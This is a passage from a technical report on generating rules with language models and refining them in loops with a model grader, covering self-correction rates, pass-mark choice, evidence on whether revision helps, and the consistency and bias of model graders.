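Llama corrected a larger share of its wrong answers than Olmo did, but its accuracy still fell. It started with many more correct answers than wrong ones, and it changed more answers from correct to wrong than from wrong to correct.

#### How well the formula fits

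The formula for several rounds comes from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. They tested it on eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, and eight benchmarks, though not on every combination. They estimated C and S from a single round, predicted the accuracy of later rounds and compared the predictions with the results of five actual rounds. Measured accuracy stayed close to the predictions and approached the predicted limit without passing it. When the researchers set the starting accuracy of Llama 3 8B to values from 0% to 100%, accuracy always moved towards the same final value. In most of the tests, they asked the question again. When they used the prompt "Are you sure?", Llama's accuracy on school maths problems fell towards a lower limit, as in the falling case above.

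This supports the general shape well, but the paper shows the fit only in graphs, and many formulas could fit a curve that flattens within five rounds. Yang and colleagues also assume that C and S are the same in every round, which they checked directly only for Llama 3 8B. In their set-up, the model saw only its latest answer, which makes constant rates more plausible than in the many revision loops that also keep earlier versions and criticisms in the prompt.

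The average repair rate can fall between rounds even if the model stays the same, because the easy repairs come first. Suppose that ten rules are false, and that the generator has a 60% chance of repairing each of five and no chance of repairing the others. The average repair rate in the first round is 30%, so about three rules become correct. Only about two of the remaining seven can be repaired, so the average rate falls to 17%, and a forecast based on the first round would be too optimistic.

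*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports what looks like such a case. A DeepSeek model corrected about 20% of its errors in the first round and gained little afterwards, while GPT-3.5 and a Claude model kept improving and had corrected 68% and 61% of theirs by the third. If DeepSeek had kept repairing 20% of its remaining errors each round, it would have corrected 49% by then, unless it was also undoing earlier corrections. To stay at 20%, it would have had to undo four out of five of its corrections in each later round, which is hard to believe.

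Reitich's experiments show that the rates also depend on the mix of tasks. Models solved arithmetic problems again after seeing another model's worked solution. When the mix of simple and complex problems stayed the same, a single pair of rates predicted the new accuracy with an average error of 0.8 percentage points. When all the problems had the same complexity, the average error was 7.1 points, or 3.8 with separate rates for each level. When Reitich combined the rates for two successive steps, the prediction for one group of problems was 12 points off. The recursion is therefore a reasonable guide to the next round on similar rules, but the limit it gives is much less certain.

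#### What changes when accepted rules leave the loop

The recursion sends every rule back for revision in every round. With a pass mark, an accepted rule leaves the loop, so the generator can no longer damage or repair it. At GPT-4's rates on the ULogic sample, 39 of every 100 rules would be false but accepted in the first round. Even if the generator then repaired every rejected rule, only 61% of the final rules would be correct. Redrawing gives 51%, so revision could improve on it by at most ten points. To exceed 61%, the developer would have to reduce the number of false rules accepted in the first round.

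### Where to set the pass mark

Raising the pass mark lowers both t and f. The ten invented rules about conductivity, ice and other everyday science from the start of the report show what this does to precision:

| Pass mark | Correct rules accepted | False rules accepted | Precision | Correct rules rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6 | 2 | 75% | 0 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 2 | 71% | 1 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 1 | 80% | 2 |
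| 0.9 | 3 | 0 | 100% | 3 |

Raising the pass mark usually improves precision, but not always. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.7 removes one correct rule and no false ones. Raising it to 0.9 removes every false rule, but also half of the correct ones.

Rejecting a correct rule does more harm when the generator doesn't get another try. Iyengar examined an AI agent that fixes real software faults, with a language model grading each fix. With one attempt per fault, a pass mark of 0.5 reduced the share of faults fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the grader rejected good fixes and the agent couldn't replace them. On a set of labelled faults, the best choice was no pass mark for one attempt, a lenient one for two attempts and a stricter one for four or more. For rules, a strict pass mark makes sense if the generator can easily produce many candidates, or if a false rule does more harm than a missing one.

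With a very large number of candidates, a developer could set an extremely high mark or just take the top-scoring rule. In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove that redrawing until a candidate reaches the pass mark and picking the best of many candidates reach the same accuracy when computation is unlimited. They also prove that results with a few candidates generally cannot predict that accuracy, because it depends on the very highest scores, which a small test rarely includes. Iyengar found that these scores can be misleading. On MATH-500, picking the answer with the highest combined score from many graders was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% when the graders only accepted or rejected answers. But on GPQA, the same method was right about 43% of the time, worse than using a single accept-or-reject verdict (46% to 49%).

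The safest way to choose a mark is to test it on labelled items that were not used to build the system. Sometimes no mark will work. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a model that voted 16 times on whether each proof from a university maths competition was valid. The mark was meant to reject no more than 5% of valid proofs and was set using 100 valid proofs. At least two of these received 16 votes for rejection, so even a unanimous vote was not strong enough evidence to reject a proof. The resulting mark rejected none of the 58 invalid proofs in the test. When the model instead had to propose specific errors and vote on each one, a mark set the same way rejected 45 of the 58 invalid proofs and two of 50 valid ones.

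A pass mark also has to suit the model that generates the answers. Iyengar compared wrong answers from a smaller and a larger Llama model, using 19 graders trained to give scores. With the same pass mark for both models, 16 of the 19 graders accepted more wrong answers from the larger one. When he set a separate mark for each model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only nine graders still accepted more from the larger model, which is what chance would produce.

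#### Scores just above the mark

Random variation in grades makes rules that barely pass look better than they are. Suppose 80 of 100 rules would average 0.7 over many gradings, and the other 20 would average 0.9. Each grade is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low, and the pass mark is 0.8. All 20 of the better rules pass, half with a grade of 0.8 and half with 1.0. But 40 of the weaker rules also pass, because their grades are 0.1 too high, at 0.8.

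Of the 50 rules graded 0.8, 40 are weaker rules that were graded too high by chance. If the grader scored these 50 again, they would average 0.74. This happens because many more rules lie just below the mark than above it. If the mark were well below most of the grades, rules near it would be more likely to have been graded too low by chance. But wherever the mark is, the rules that pass are overrated as a group, because a rule is more likely to pass when its grade is too high than when it is too low. Here the 60 accepted rules average 0.83 and would average 0.77 if graded again.

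A loop adds to this by stopping as soon as a rule gets a high enough grade. If the generator returns the 40 rejected rules with only their wording changed, half of them will pass the next time they are graded. A developer who wants to report how good the accepted rules are should therefore grade them again and use only the new grades.

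## Does revising against the model's own grade improve the result?

Early studies conflicted on whether a model fixes more than it spoils when it revises its own work. *Self-Refine* (2023) described a loop in which one model is prompted separately to write an output, give feedback on it, and rewrite it using that feedback. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (Javaji, Gauri and Zhu, 2025) put its reported gains at 5 to 40 percentage points across tasks. Later in 2023, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues) tested models that had only their own judgement to go on. The models struggled to correct their reasoning and sometimes did worse after trying.

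The two papers used different kinds of task, which explains some of the disagreement. *Self-Refine* included tasks such as making a chatbot's reply more engaging and making a program run faster, where a first attempt usually leaves something to improve. An answer to a reasoning problem is right or wrong, so changing a right answer makes it wrong. Rules resemble both kinds of task, because a rewrite can make a rule clearer or more precise but can also make a true rule false.

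### Detection rules at Amazon

The best evidence for revision comes from RuleForge. Its grader scores each detection rule for sensitivity and specificity, with pass marks of 0.5 and 0.7.

Garg and colleagues tested the grader on 100 generated rules by comparing the product of the two scores with the results of RuleForge's test on live web traffic. The AUROC was 0.75 and the calibration error was 0.17. The pass marks are fairly lenient, since a rule that only just reaches both has a combined score of 0.35.

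They then generated rules for 50 vulnerabilities twice, with up to five retries each time. In the first run, each rule only had to pass a set of made-up web requests, and the generator received only the number of requests the rule had passed. The second run added the grader's scores and reasons. It produced the same number of true positives (good rules), 67% fewer false positives, and 71% fewer rules that matched no traffic. The paper gives no counts, but by these percentages the ratio of good rules to false positives tripled. If the first run had produced ten of each, precision would have risen from 50% to about 75%.

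This is a large improvement, but the second run changed two things. The grader filtered out weak rules, and the generator received reasons for each rejection. Filtering alone could explain much of the fall in false positives.

Filtering alone probably does not account for all of the result. Suppose the scores of good and bad rules follow two bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.75, a pass mark strict enough to remove 67% of the bad rules would also remove about 30% of the good ones. Since the number of good rules did not fall, the retries probably replaced the ones the filter removed. But new rules written from the original prompt, without the reasons for rejection, might have replaced them just as well. A third run that discarded each rejected rule and started again would show whether revision helped.

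Chance may also have affected the results, because Garg and colleagues ran each version once, on 50 vulnerabilities, with settings that make the generator's output vary. The generator and grader were both Claude models, so the grader may have scored the rules too high. That should not have inflated the results, because the categories appear to come from the traffic test, not the grader. If anything, the bias would have let more bad rules through.

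#### What to ask the grader

Garg and colleagues first tried a simpler method, in which the generator stated its confidence in each rule as it wrote it. The scores all fell between 0.7 and 0.9 and did not usefully separate good rules from bad. With a pass mark of 0.7, every rule would have passed, so the generator would never have revised any of them.

The grader was more accurate and better calibrated when it estimated the probability that a rule had a problem than when it estimated the probability that it was right. Specific questions, based on what security engineers look for, also worked better than generic ones.

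The grader's reasons matter as much as its scores because the reasons show the generator what to change. Garg and colleagues compared the grader's reasons with an expert's for nine rules and found that they matched for six. In one of these, both objected that a pattern was too loose, and the grader explained that it would catch any query parameter containing a single quotation mark. For the other three, the grader was overconfident and missed limitations that the expert had found. Nine rules are too few to estimate how often this happens, but a generator is unlikely to fix a fault that the grader has not mentioned.

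### Eight versions of a table

The most detailed evidence against revision comes from Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*. In the study, a model receives a picture of a table and writes HTML code to reproduce it. This task differs from rule writing, but it is useful for research because software can score every version exactly, from 0 to 1, on how closely its structure and contents match a reference version. Neither the generator nor the grader had access to the reference or the score.

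Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model, wrote a first version of each table and then revised it seven times. Before each revision, the same model graded the latest version from 0 to 100 and listed up to five errors. There was no pass mark, so the model revised even versions it had graded 100.

On 476 tables from company reports, the average score fell from 0.792 to 0.772 after revision. About 42% of the tables got worse and 24% got better. On 272 tables from a wider range of documents, the average rose by 0.002, which chance could explain, with 26% getting worse and 21% getting better. Although this average barely changed, some tables got much worse. Scores fell by more than 0.10 on 4% of these tables and on 12% of those from company reports.

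Choosing the best of the eight versions of each table would have raised the average by 0.019 for the financial tables and 0.026 for the others. Choosing the version with the highest grade, or the earliest of those tied, lowered the average for the financial tables by 0.006 and raised it for the others by 0.007.

When two versions of a financial table differed, the grader gave them the same grade 49% of the time, and 42% of the time when their true scores were at least 0.05 apart. For the mixed documents, the figures were 38% and 24%. The same version also did not always get the same grade. When Kim had the model grade 312 versions three times each, all three grades matched for only 68.6% of them.

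#### Accepting only clear improvements

A developer might try to prevent the damage by keeping the old version unless the new one scores clearly higher. Kim applied this policy to the recorded versions, varying how much higher the new score had to be. The table shows how many of the graded tables ended with a revised version and how the average score changed.

| Required margin | Financial tables revised (of 476) | Change in score | Mixed tables revised (of 272) | Change in score |
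|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 302 | −0.018 | 124 | +0.005 |
| 20 points | 12 | −0.002 | 27 | +0.012 |
| 40 points | 5 | −0.001 | 15 | +0.009 |
| 60 points | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.000 |
| 80 or 100 points | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No margin helped on both sets. For the financial tables, only margins that rejected every revision avoided a loss. A margin of 20 points helped on the mixed documents, and the gain was statistically significant, but Kim picked that margin after seeing the results. In a live loop, the policy would also change which version the generator revised next, so the results could differ.

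The policy most like a pass mark was to stop at the first version in which the grader found no errors. It lowered the average for the financial tables by 0.016 and raised the other average by 0.006, which chance could explain.

#### Removing the feedback

To test whether bad advice from the grader caused the damage, Kim ran another loop in which the generator received its previous version and a general request to improve it, but no list of errors. On the 99 financial tables that both loops completed, the average loss was 0.0122 both with and without feedback.

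Feedback still made the generator more likely to change the table. With it, 54% of revisions left the table unchanged, compared with 84% without it. The two loops' results for the same table differed by 0.04 on average, but these differences cancelled out across tables, with feedback doing better on 35 and worse on 30. Asking the generator to rewrite a table was enough to cause the average loss, even without specific criticism.

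The size of that loss is uncertain. When Kim later reran the loop without feedback, the average barely changed (0.0000 in one run and +0.0007 in another). The difference may be due to a change in how the provider ran the model, but Kim could not confirm this. The comparison between the two loops is therefore stronger evidence than the average loss.

Some revisions also lowered the score by departing from the reference's conventions. In one example, the first version put a section label in an ordinary cell, as the reference did. The grader's feedback was that this obscured the hierarchy, so the generator turned the label into a heading across the full width of the table. The score fell, though a reader might not have minded the change. Of 48 criticisms that Kim examined, 28 conflicted with the reference, mostly over conventions like this one.

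Similarly, if a grader rejected the commonsense rule about allergies because some allergies are mild, the generator might add so many conditions that the rule is no longer useful.

Correct criticism seemed to help. Of the criticisms the generator acted on, 11 of the 12 correct ones were followed by a higher score, and 13 of the 16 that conflicted with the reference were followed by a lower one. When Kim relabelled the criticisms without seeing the first labels, the counts were 7 of 8 and 13 of 20. The samples are small, but they suggest that a loop with a more accurate grader could have done better.

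### Errors that carry over from the draft

Even an accurate rejection can make the next answer worse, because the rejected draft usually stays in the prompt. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in 11 reasoning models. Each model answered a question from scratch, then answered it again after reading a wrong solution, usually with an instruction to check that solution first. The questions were ones that strong open models got right only some of the time. The table gives examples from two school maths competitions (AIME and HMMT) and from the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers to make 24.

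| Model | Task | Correct from scratch | Correct after one wrong draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | AIME 2024 | 52% | 18% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Game of 24 | 78% | 42% |
| Qwen3-32B | Game of 24 | 78% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | HMMT 2025 | 91% | 85% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | HMMT 2025 | 99% | 99% |

The strongest models lost little, though the competition sets were small (10 problems for AIME 2024 and 21 for HMMT 2025). Most of the open models lost 10 to 20 percentage points on mathematics, and GPT-OSS-20B lost more.

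The Game of 24 shows how a wrong draft influences revision. A solution such as (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4 can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the ends of the branches and the operations where they join. Software can then count how many changes turn one tree into another. After reading a wrong draft, the models wrote solutions whose trees were closer to the draft's tree than those of the solutions they wrote from scratch. They were following the draft's approach, though not simply copying it.

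Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not remove the effect on most tasks. Some models recovered when they had worked out for themselves that the draft was wrong, and Nvidia's Nemotron models sometimes did better than when they started from scratch. GPT-OSS-20B remained much worse. A low grade by itself may therefore not stop a bad rule from influencing the generator. But Cheng and colleagues told the models only that the draft was wrong, not where the mistake was. Specific reasons, like those in RuleForge, might help more.

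If a model is right 52% of the time from scratch but 18% of the time after seeing a wrong attempt, as in these results, the developer should discard a rejected rule and have the model write a new one without seeing it. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from round to round when it revised its own answers, whereas taking a majority vote among separate answers raised it. Revising makes sense only if the grader's reasons raise accuracy more than seeing the old draft lowers it.

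Developers can reduce the effect. Cheng and colleagues had models filter a draft first, keeping only the steps that seemed correct and useful. On the HMMT problems, this raised GPT-OSS-20B's score from 21% to 46%, still below the 59% it scored when working from scratch. Training the model to start over after finding an error also helped, but made it worse at using correct drafts.

#### Revising rules after accurate feedback

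In an older experiment that looked at rules directly, He, Zhang and colleagues (2024, *IDEA*) gave 300 puzzles with hidden rules to models from 2024 and earlier, including GPT-4o. In one kind of puzzle, each digit of a door code is the number of paintings of a certain type and colour. The model proposes a rule, tries a code, learns which digits are right, and can then revise its rule.

Graduate students judged the revisions on half of the puzzles. Fewer than 20% of the models' revised rules were better than the ones they replaced, compared with 40% for people. The feedback came from the puzzle itself, so inaccurate grading cannot explain this result. The models often failed to detect that a result contradicted their rule, and Llama 3 70B rarely revised its rule in one type of puzzle.

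The comparison with people is not quite fair, because people had more room to improve. Their first guess at the rule was right about 10% of the time, while GPT-4o's was right about 30%. Stating and revising rules seemed useful overall, since GPT-4o solved 50% of the puzzles this way and 43% when it chose one action after another. But this method also had the model write plans, which may explain some or all of the gain.

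### What further rounds add

When revision helps, most of the gain comes early. In *GIER*, Dewri (2025) had models score their answers from 0 to 10 on several written criteria, explain each score, and revise. This ran for five rounds on 100 examples of each task. In one task, GPT-4.1 had to find all the evidence in a scientific abstract for or against a claim. In another, it had to pick out the sentences of a privacy policy that answered a question.

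| Round | Evidence found in abstracts | Relevant policy sentences found | Chosen policy sentences that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 74% | 45% | 68% |
| 1 | 80% | 52% | 61% |
| 2 | 84% | 58% | 57% |
| 3 | 86% | 63% | 54% |
| 4 | 86% | 65% | 54% |
| 5 | 85% | 66% | 53% |

The gains were limited to finding more of the relevant text. GPT-4.1 found more of the relevant policy sentences by choosing more sentences, so a smaller share of its choices were relevant. It also answered more of the 50 questions that the policy did not answer, 33 at the end compared with 21 at the start. In the other task, it found more evidence but was no better at deciding whether the abstract supported the claim, which it got right 92% of the time before and after.

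In both tasks, GPT-4.1 improved on coverage, which was one of the criteria. By analogy, a model that revises its rules after grading them for clarity or completeness may well make them clearer or more complete, but that would not make them any more likely to be true.

Much of the improvement came from including the grading criteria in the first prompt. Without the criteria, GPT-4.1 found 63% of the evidence in the abstracts. Adding them raised this to 74%, and five rounds of revision raised it to 85%. In a third task, which compared the model's reasoning with people's, adding the criteria produced all of the improvement. A developer can therefore get some of the gain without revision by showing the generator the grading criteria before it writes its first rule.

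#### Twelve rounds without a grade

Javaji and colleagues ran a longer test, in which four models each worked on 50 scientific ideas, 50 coding problems and 50 hard maths problems for 12 rounds. The models received a fixed instruction, such as "improve it" or "elaborate on each step", but no grades.

The programs passed their tests most often in the first round, when Claude Sonnet 4's pass rate was up to 90%. By the fourth round, the stronger models' pass rates had often fallen close to zero, and with vague instructions their programs grew to more than 30 times their original length. But in mathematics, accuracy rose from 32% to 45% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 7% to 41% for the small Llama 3.1 8B. The instruction to elaborate worked best, raising Llama's accuracy to 82%.

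Neither result is strong evidence about a loop that uses grades. After the first round, the models saw only their previous answer and the instruction, not the original problem, so a program could fail its tests because the model no longer knew what the program had to do. The maths results have a different weakness, because a Gemini model marked the answers. It had the correct answers to compare them with, but longer explanations may have made its marking more generous, and 82% is surprisingly high on olympiad-level problems for a model as small as the one tested.

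The test suggests that the prompt for each rewrite should include the source material and the original instructions. Without them, the generator may produce a polished rule that no longer serves its purpose.

### Room for improvement

The simplest way to reconcile these findings is that revision helps when the first version is poor and hurts when it is good, because a poor version has more errors to repair and less correct material to damage. Kim tested this by running the same loop on 100 tables with six generators, always with the same Gemini grader.

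| Generator | Score of first version | Change after seven revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.568 | +0.092 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.717 | +0.002 |
| MiniMax M3 | 0.776 | −0.015 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 0.783 | −0.010 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.788 | −0.012 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.856 | −0.064 |

The generator with the worst first versions gained the most, and the one with the best first versions lost the most. Of the other four changes, only Gemini's was statistically significant.

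Kim also measured room for improvement as the gap between the first version and the best of the eight. Generators with a larger gap tended to gain more, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Part of this correlation is automatic, because a loop that improves its tables also raises the score of its best version. The scores of the first versions do not have this problem, and they show much the same pattern.

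A similar pattern appeared within Gemini's tables. On average, the loop with feedback did better than the one without it by 0.030 on the quarter of tables with the lowest first scores, but worse by 0.020 on the quarter with the highest. Each group had only about 25 tables, so this is suggestive at most.

Room for improvement cannot fully explain whether revision helps. GPT-OSS-20B got only about half of the AIME problems right from scratch, but it still did worse when given a wrong draft. The models in the hidden-rule puzzles also had many wrong rules to correct, but most of their revisions did not improve the rules.

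A developer who does not know which rules are wrong cannot tell how much room there is for improvement. A small labelled sample would give an estimate. If nearly all of the model's original rules in that sample were correct, revision would probably not be worth the risk.

### Telling one version from another

A loop also needs a grader that can recognise an improvement, and the graders in RuleForge and Kim's study look very different in this respect. RuleForge's grader had an AUROC of 0.75. If a tie counts as half right, the grader in Kim's study put two different versions of a table in the correct order about 56% of the time for financial tables and about 48% of the time for tables from the mixed documents, both close to the 50% expected by chance.

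But the two figures measure different skills. RuleForge's grader separated good rules from bad ones across a set that could include rules for different vulnerabilities, some much easier than others. Kim's grader compared versions of the same table. Landesberg's results, described earlier, showed that a grader can be reasonable at the first task and poor at the second. RuleForge's grader might therefore do worse at comparing two drafts of the same rule, a task Garg and colleagues did not test.

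Changing the grader did not solve the problem for financial tables. Kim had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 regrade the versions of 75 tables. Both gave fewer ties than Gemini, but when they gave versions different grades, GPT-5.4 favoured the better one only 46% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 only 58%. Comparing versions side by side, which had helped in Landesberg's experiment, did no better than random choice on these tables.

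Better grading would help a developer choose among versions and know when to stop revising, but it would not necessarily make the revisions better. Cheng and colleagues correctly warned their models that the draft was wrong, and He and colleagues gave theirs accurate feedback, but in both studies the next attempt often failed.

### Keeping what is already right

The third possible explanation is that generators damage correct parts while changing others. Kim tested this one by running two loops that revised every table without feedback, starting from the same first versions. In one loop Kim asked the generator only to improve the table, and in the other Kim told it to keep the existing version unless the picture clearly showed an error.

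The instruction reduced the number of financial tables whose scores fell by more than 0.10 from 17 to 4 out of 476. For the mixed documents, the number fell from 6 to 2 out of 272, which could be chance. The instruction did not raise the average score, and it made the loop safer mainly because the generator did less.

The instruction to leave things alone may not prevent losses when the generator revises using the grader's criticism. In an earlier run on 99 financial tables, the instruction cut severe losses from 8% to 1% when there was no feedback. When the generator also received a list of errors, severe losses were 12% with the instruction and 11% without it. Kim treats this comparison as exploratory, partly because outputs were cut off more often in some conditions than in others. Still, it is plausible that a generator would act on a list of supposed errors despite a general request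 to leave things alone.

A pass mark protects rules in a different way, by leaving accepted ones unchanged, so the correct rules at risk are those the grader rejects. One of the invented rules from earlier in the report, "dissolving sugar in water raises its boiling point", is true but had a grade of only 0.60. If the grader's feedback was that sugar does not form ions, the generator might change the rule to say that only salts have this effect, which is false. Requiring the grader to give a specific counterexample before any revision might prevent this, since none exists, though a grader can also produce a false one.

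RuleForge and Kim's loop differ in all of these respects. RuleForge had a grader with some ability to separate good rules from bad, and it left accepted rules alone. Kim's main loop started with fairly good tables, used a grader that could barely rank them, and rewrote every table seven times. The contrast fits all three explanations, so it cannot show how much each contributes. Neither study revised general statements, such as the conductivity rule, whose truth the model has to judge from its own knowledge.

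## Do repeated runs give the same grades and the same rules?

Running the whole process twice from the same prompt usually produces two different sets of rules. The runs can diverge at three points. The generator may write different rules at the start. The grader may grade the same rule differently, so the rule passes in one run and goes back for rewriting in the other. The generator may also rewrite the same rejected rule in different ways.

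Suppose both runs start with the false conductivity rule, and the pass mark is 0.8. In the first run, the grader gives the rule 0.85, so it stays. In the second run, the grader gives it 0.75 and mentions sugar. The generator might then limit the rule to ionic compounds, which makes it true, or add "except sugar", which leaves ethanol as a counterexample.

It helps to measure the three sources separately, because grading a rule ten times does nothing about differences in which rules the generator wrote. Researchers usually report spread as a standard deviation. Its square, the variance, is more convenient here because the variances of independent sources add up:

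Total variance = variance from new rules + variance from new grades + variance from new revisions

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical output

Much of the variation is deliberate. A model draws each token at random, with probabilities that come from its raw scores in the same way as P(True). A setting called temperature, T, controls how far the draw favours high scores. For a token with score s:

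Probability = e^(s/T) / (sum of e^(s/T) over all tokens)

If only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance of being chosen at T = 1 and an 88% chance at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, its chance approaches 100%, so "temperature zero" means always taking the token with the highest score. The output would then be identical on every run if the scores were identical on every run.

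The scores a model gives to possible next tokens can change slightly between runs. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can affect the total. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A provider's servers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text then builds on that different token.

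*The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) cites experiments by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy varied by up to 15% between identical runs, even at settings meant to remove randomness. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 11 models grade essays repeatedly at temperatures of 0.7 and zero. Lowering the temperature to zero removed 38% to 100% of the variance in repeated grades, depending on the model, and only one model became fully deterministic.

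### The same item graded again

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open models grade the same material three times with the same prompt. In one benchmark, MT-Bench, the grader reads two chatbots' conversations with a user and picks the better one or calls a tie. In another, SummaC, it decides whether a summary is consistent with its source article.

The table shows how well each grader agreed with itself, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and about 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha resembles Cohen's kappa but works for any number of gradings. Researchers often treat 0.8 as the threshold for good agreement.

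| Grader | MT-Bench | SummaC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.56 | 0.79 |

A measure like this can be misleadingly low when nearly every verdict is the same, because chance alone would then produce high agreement. Shergadwala found a question on which graders agreed with themselves 99.8% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.52. That does not explain the MT-Bench results, since even Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61% of the conversations. A better explanation is that the two conversations in some pairs are about equally good, so a grader's verdict will naturally vary between runs.

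Haldar and Hockenmaier also tested two remedies on SummaC. Taking the majority of three verdicts raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. Turning off random sampling lowered it by 0.2 to 0.7 points. They conclude that removing the variation hurts performance, but the evidence is weak because those losses are no larger than the ordinary differences between runs.

#### Narrow yes-or-no criteria

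Graders are much more consistent when the question is narrow. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) had a model explore a software project and write criteria for fixing a particular bug, such as which function the fix should change. GPT-5 then judged five times whether a proposed fix met each criterion. Its verdict changed at least once on 2% of the criteria written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 9% of those written by Qwen3-32B. Raghavendra and colleagues attribute this consistency to their instructions, which required each criterion to cover one point and make sense by itself. The difference between the two models is only suggestive, because the test covered 100 criteria from each.

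*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) adapted this method and tested it on a larger scale, with GPT-5.4 as the grader. Over five gradings of 400 repairs, 4.8% of the verdicts on individual criteria changed. Letting the grader use a medium amount of reasoning raised this to 6.9%. In *FinResearchBench II* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a grader marked financial reports against about a hundred criteria in a single prompt, and 9% of its verdicts changed over three gradings.

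These percentages depend on the number of gradings. If a grader has a 2% chance of departing from its usual verdict each time, three gradings will differ about 6% of the time and five gradings about 10% of the time. So 9% over three gradings means a less consistent grader than 9% over five.

All three studies measured whether a piece of work meets a criterion. Whether a general rule is true is also a yes-or-no question, but a broader one, because the grader may think of different counterexamples each time. Scores on a scale can also vary more than yes-or-no answers. In the table-recognition loop, for example, three gradings of the same version often differed.

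Small differences between grades matter mainly for rules near the pass mark. If a rule's grades follow a bell curve with an average of 0.79 and a standard deviation of 0.02, the rule will reach a pass mark of 0.8 about 31% of the time. With the same standard deviation, a rule that averages 0.70 will almost never reach it.

Models may also apply a criterion consistently even though it doesn't help distinguish one report from another. Luan and colleagues had three models apply each of 14,450 criteria to ten reports, and kept the 3,687 criteria on which the models agreed about every report. For 1,087 of these, all ten reports got the same verdict, which was "yes" for 1,056 criteria. Those 1,056 are easy to apply consistently because almost any report meets them.

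#### Steady verdicts with changing reasons

The grader's reasons can vary even when its verdict does not. Shergadwala had four models answer yes-or-no questions about 320 texts from two simulated workplace applications, one for performance reviews and one for career statements. Each model graded each text 90 times at temperature zero. On average, more than 99% of the verdicts agreed.

To compare the reasons, Shergadwala extracted the main evidence from each one, such as a number or a quotation, and used software to group reasons that meant the same thing. He measured stability as the share of reasons in the largest group. This share was above 90% when the grader could point to particular items in the text, such as skills. It was only 19% for one application and 30% for the other when the question was whether the text stayed within a word limit. A grader might count 185 words in one run and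 192 in the next, and answer "yes" both times because the limit was 200.

Some of this variation is legitimate. A grader asked whether a career statement sounds action-oriented may cite "transform" in one run and "lead" in another, and both could be good evidence. The grouping was also strict, treating counts of 155 and 156 words as different reasons. But a text has only one word count, so most of the conflicting counts must be wrong.

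If a grader's reasons change between runs, this matters more in a revision loop than in an audit, because the generator uses those reasons to revise the rule. A grader could reject the same rule in every run but give different reasons, leading the generator to revise it differently each time. Measuring only the grades would miss this source of variation in the final rules.

### What averaging repeated grades can fix

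Averaging several grades removes random variation but leaves any consistent bias. Sunkavalli measured both in the main part of the essay study. Twelve models graded 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Human graders had already scored the essays.

When a model graded the same essay repeatedly, the variance averaged 1,877, a standard deviation of 43 points. Averaging three grades reduces the standard deviation to 25 points. The models' biases were often larger. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored essays 30 points higher than the human graders did, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower.

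If bias and random variation were the only sources of error, the typical error after averaging k grades would be:

Typical error = √(bias² + variance / k)

With a bias of 189 points and a variance of 1,877, the predicted error is 194 points for one grade, 191 for the average of three, and 189 for the average of a very large number. Sonnet's actual error with three grades was 243 points because it also disagreed with the human graders about particular essays, and the human scores also contain errors.

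Bias can greatly affect what passes. Judged against human scores, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the essays at a pass mark of 600. Sunkavalli then adjusted its grades by its average difference from the human scores on 100 essays. Wrong failures fell to 10%, although 16% of the essays now passed wrongly. The adjustment helped far more than repeated grading could, but it required human scores.

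A new version of a model can bring a new bias. Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who repeats a run months later could mistake such a change for a decline in the quality of the rules, so recording the model's version and regrading a fixed set of rules from time to time helps. In Sunkavalli's tests, regrading 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes.

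### New rules from the same prompt

In 2024, Sivasothy, Barnett and colleagues asked two models that are now old, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for rules to decide whether a COVID-19 patient needed medical attention (*Large language models for generating rules, yay or nay?*). They asked each model ten times at temperature 1, and both gave different rules from run to run. GPT-4 wrote two to four sets of rules, averaging two to eight conditions per set. GPT-3.5 wrote three or four sets, averaging two to four conditions.

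These counts show that the rules differed in form, but not how often they would have led to different decisions. Sivasothy and colleagues give an example of two conflicting rules. One classes a patient as urgent at a temperature of 38 °C or more, and the other does so at 37.5 °C or more if the patient is not short of breath. A patient at 37.7 °C who is breathing normally is urgent only under the second rule.

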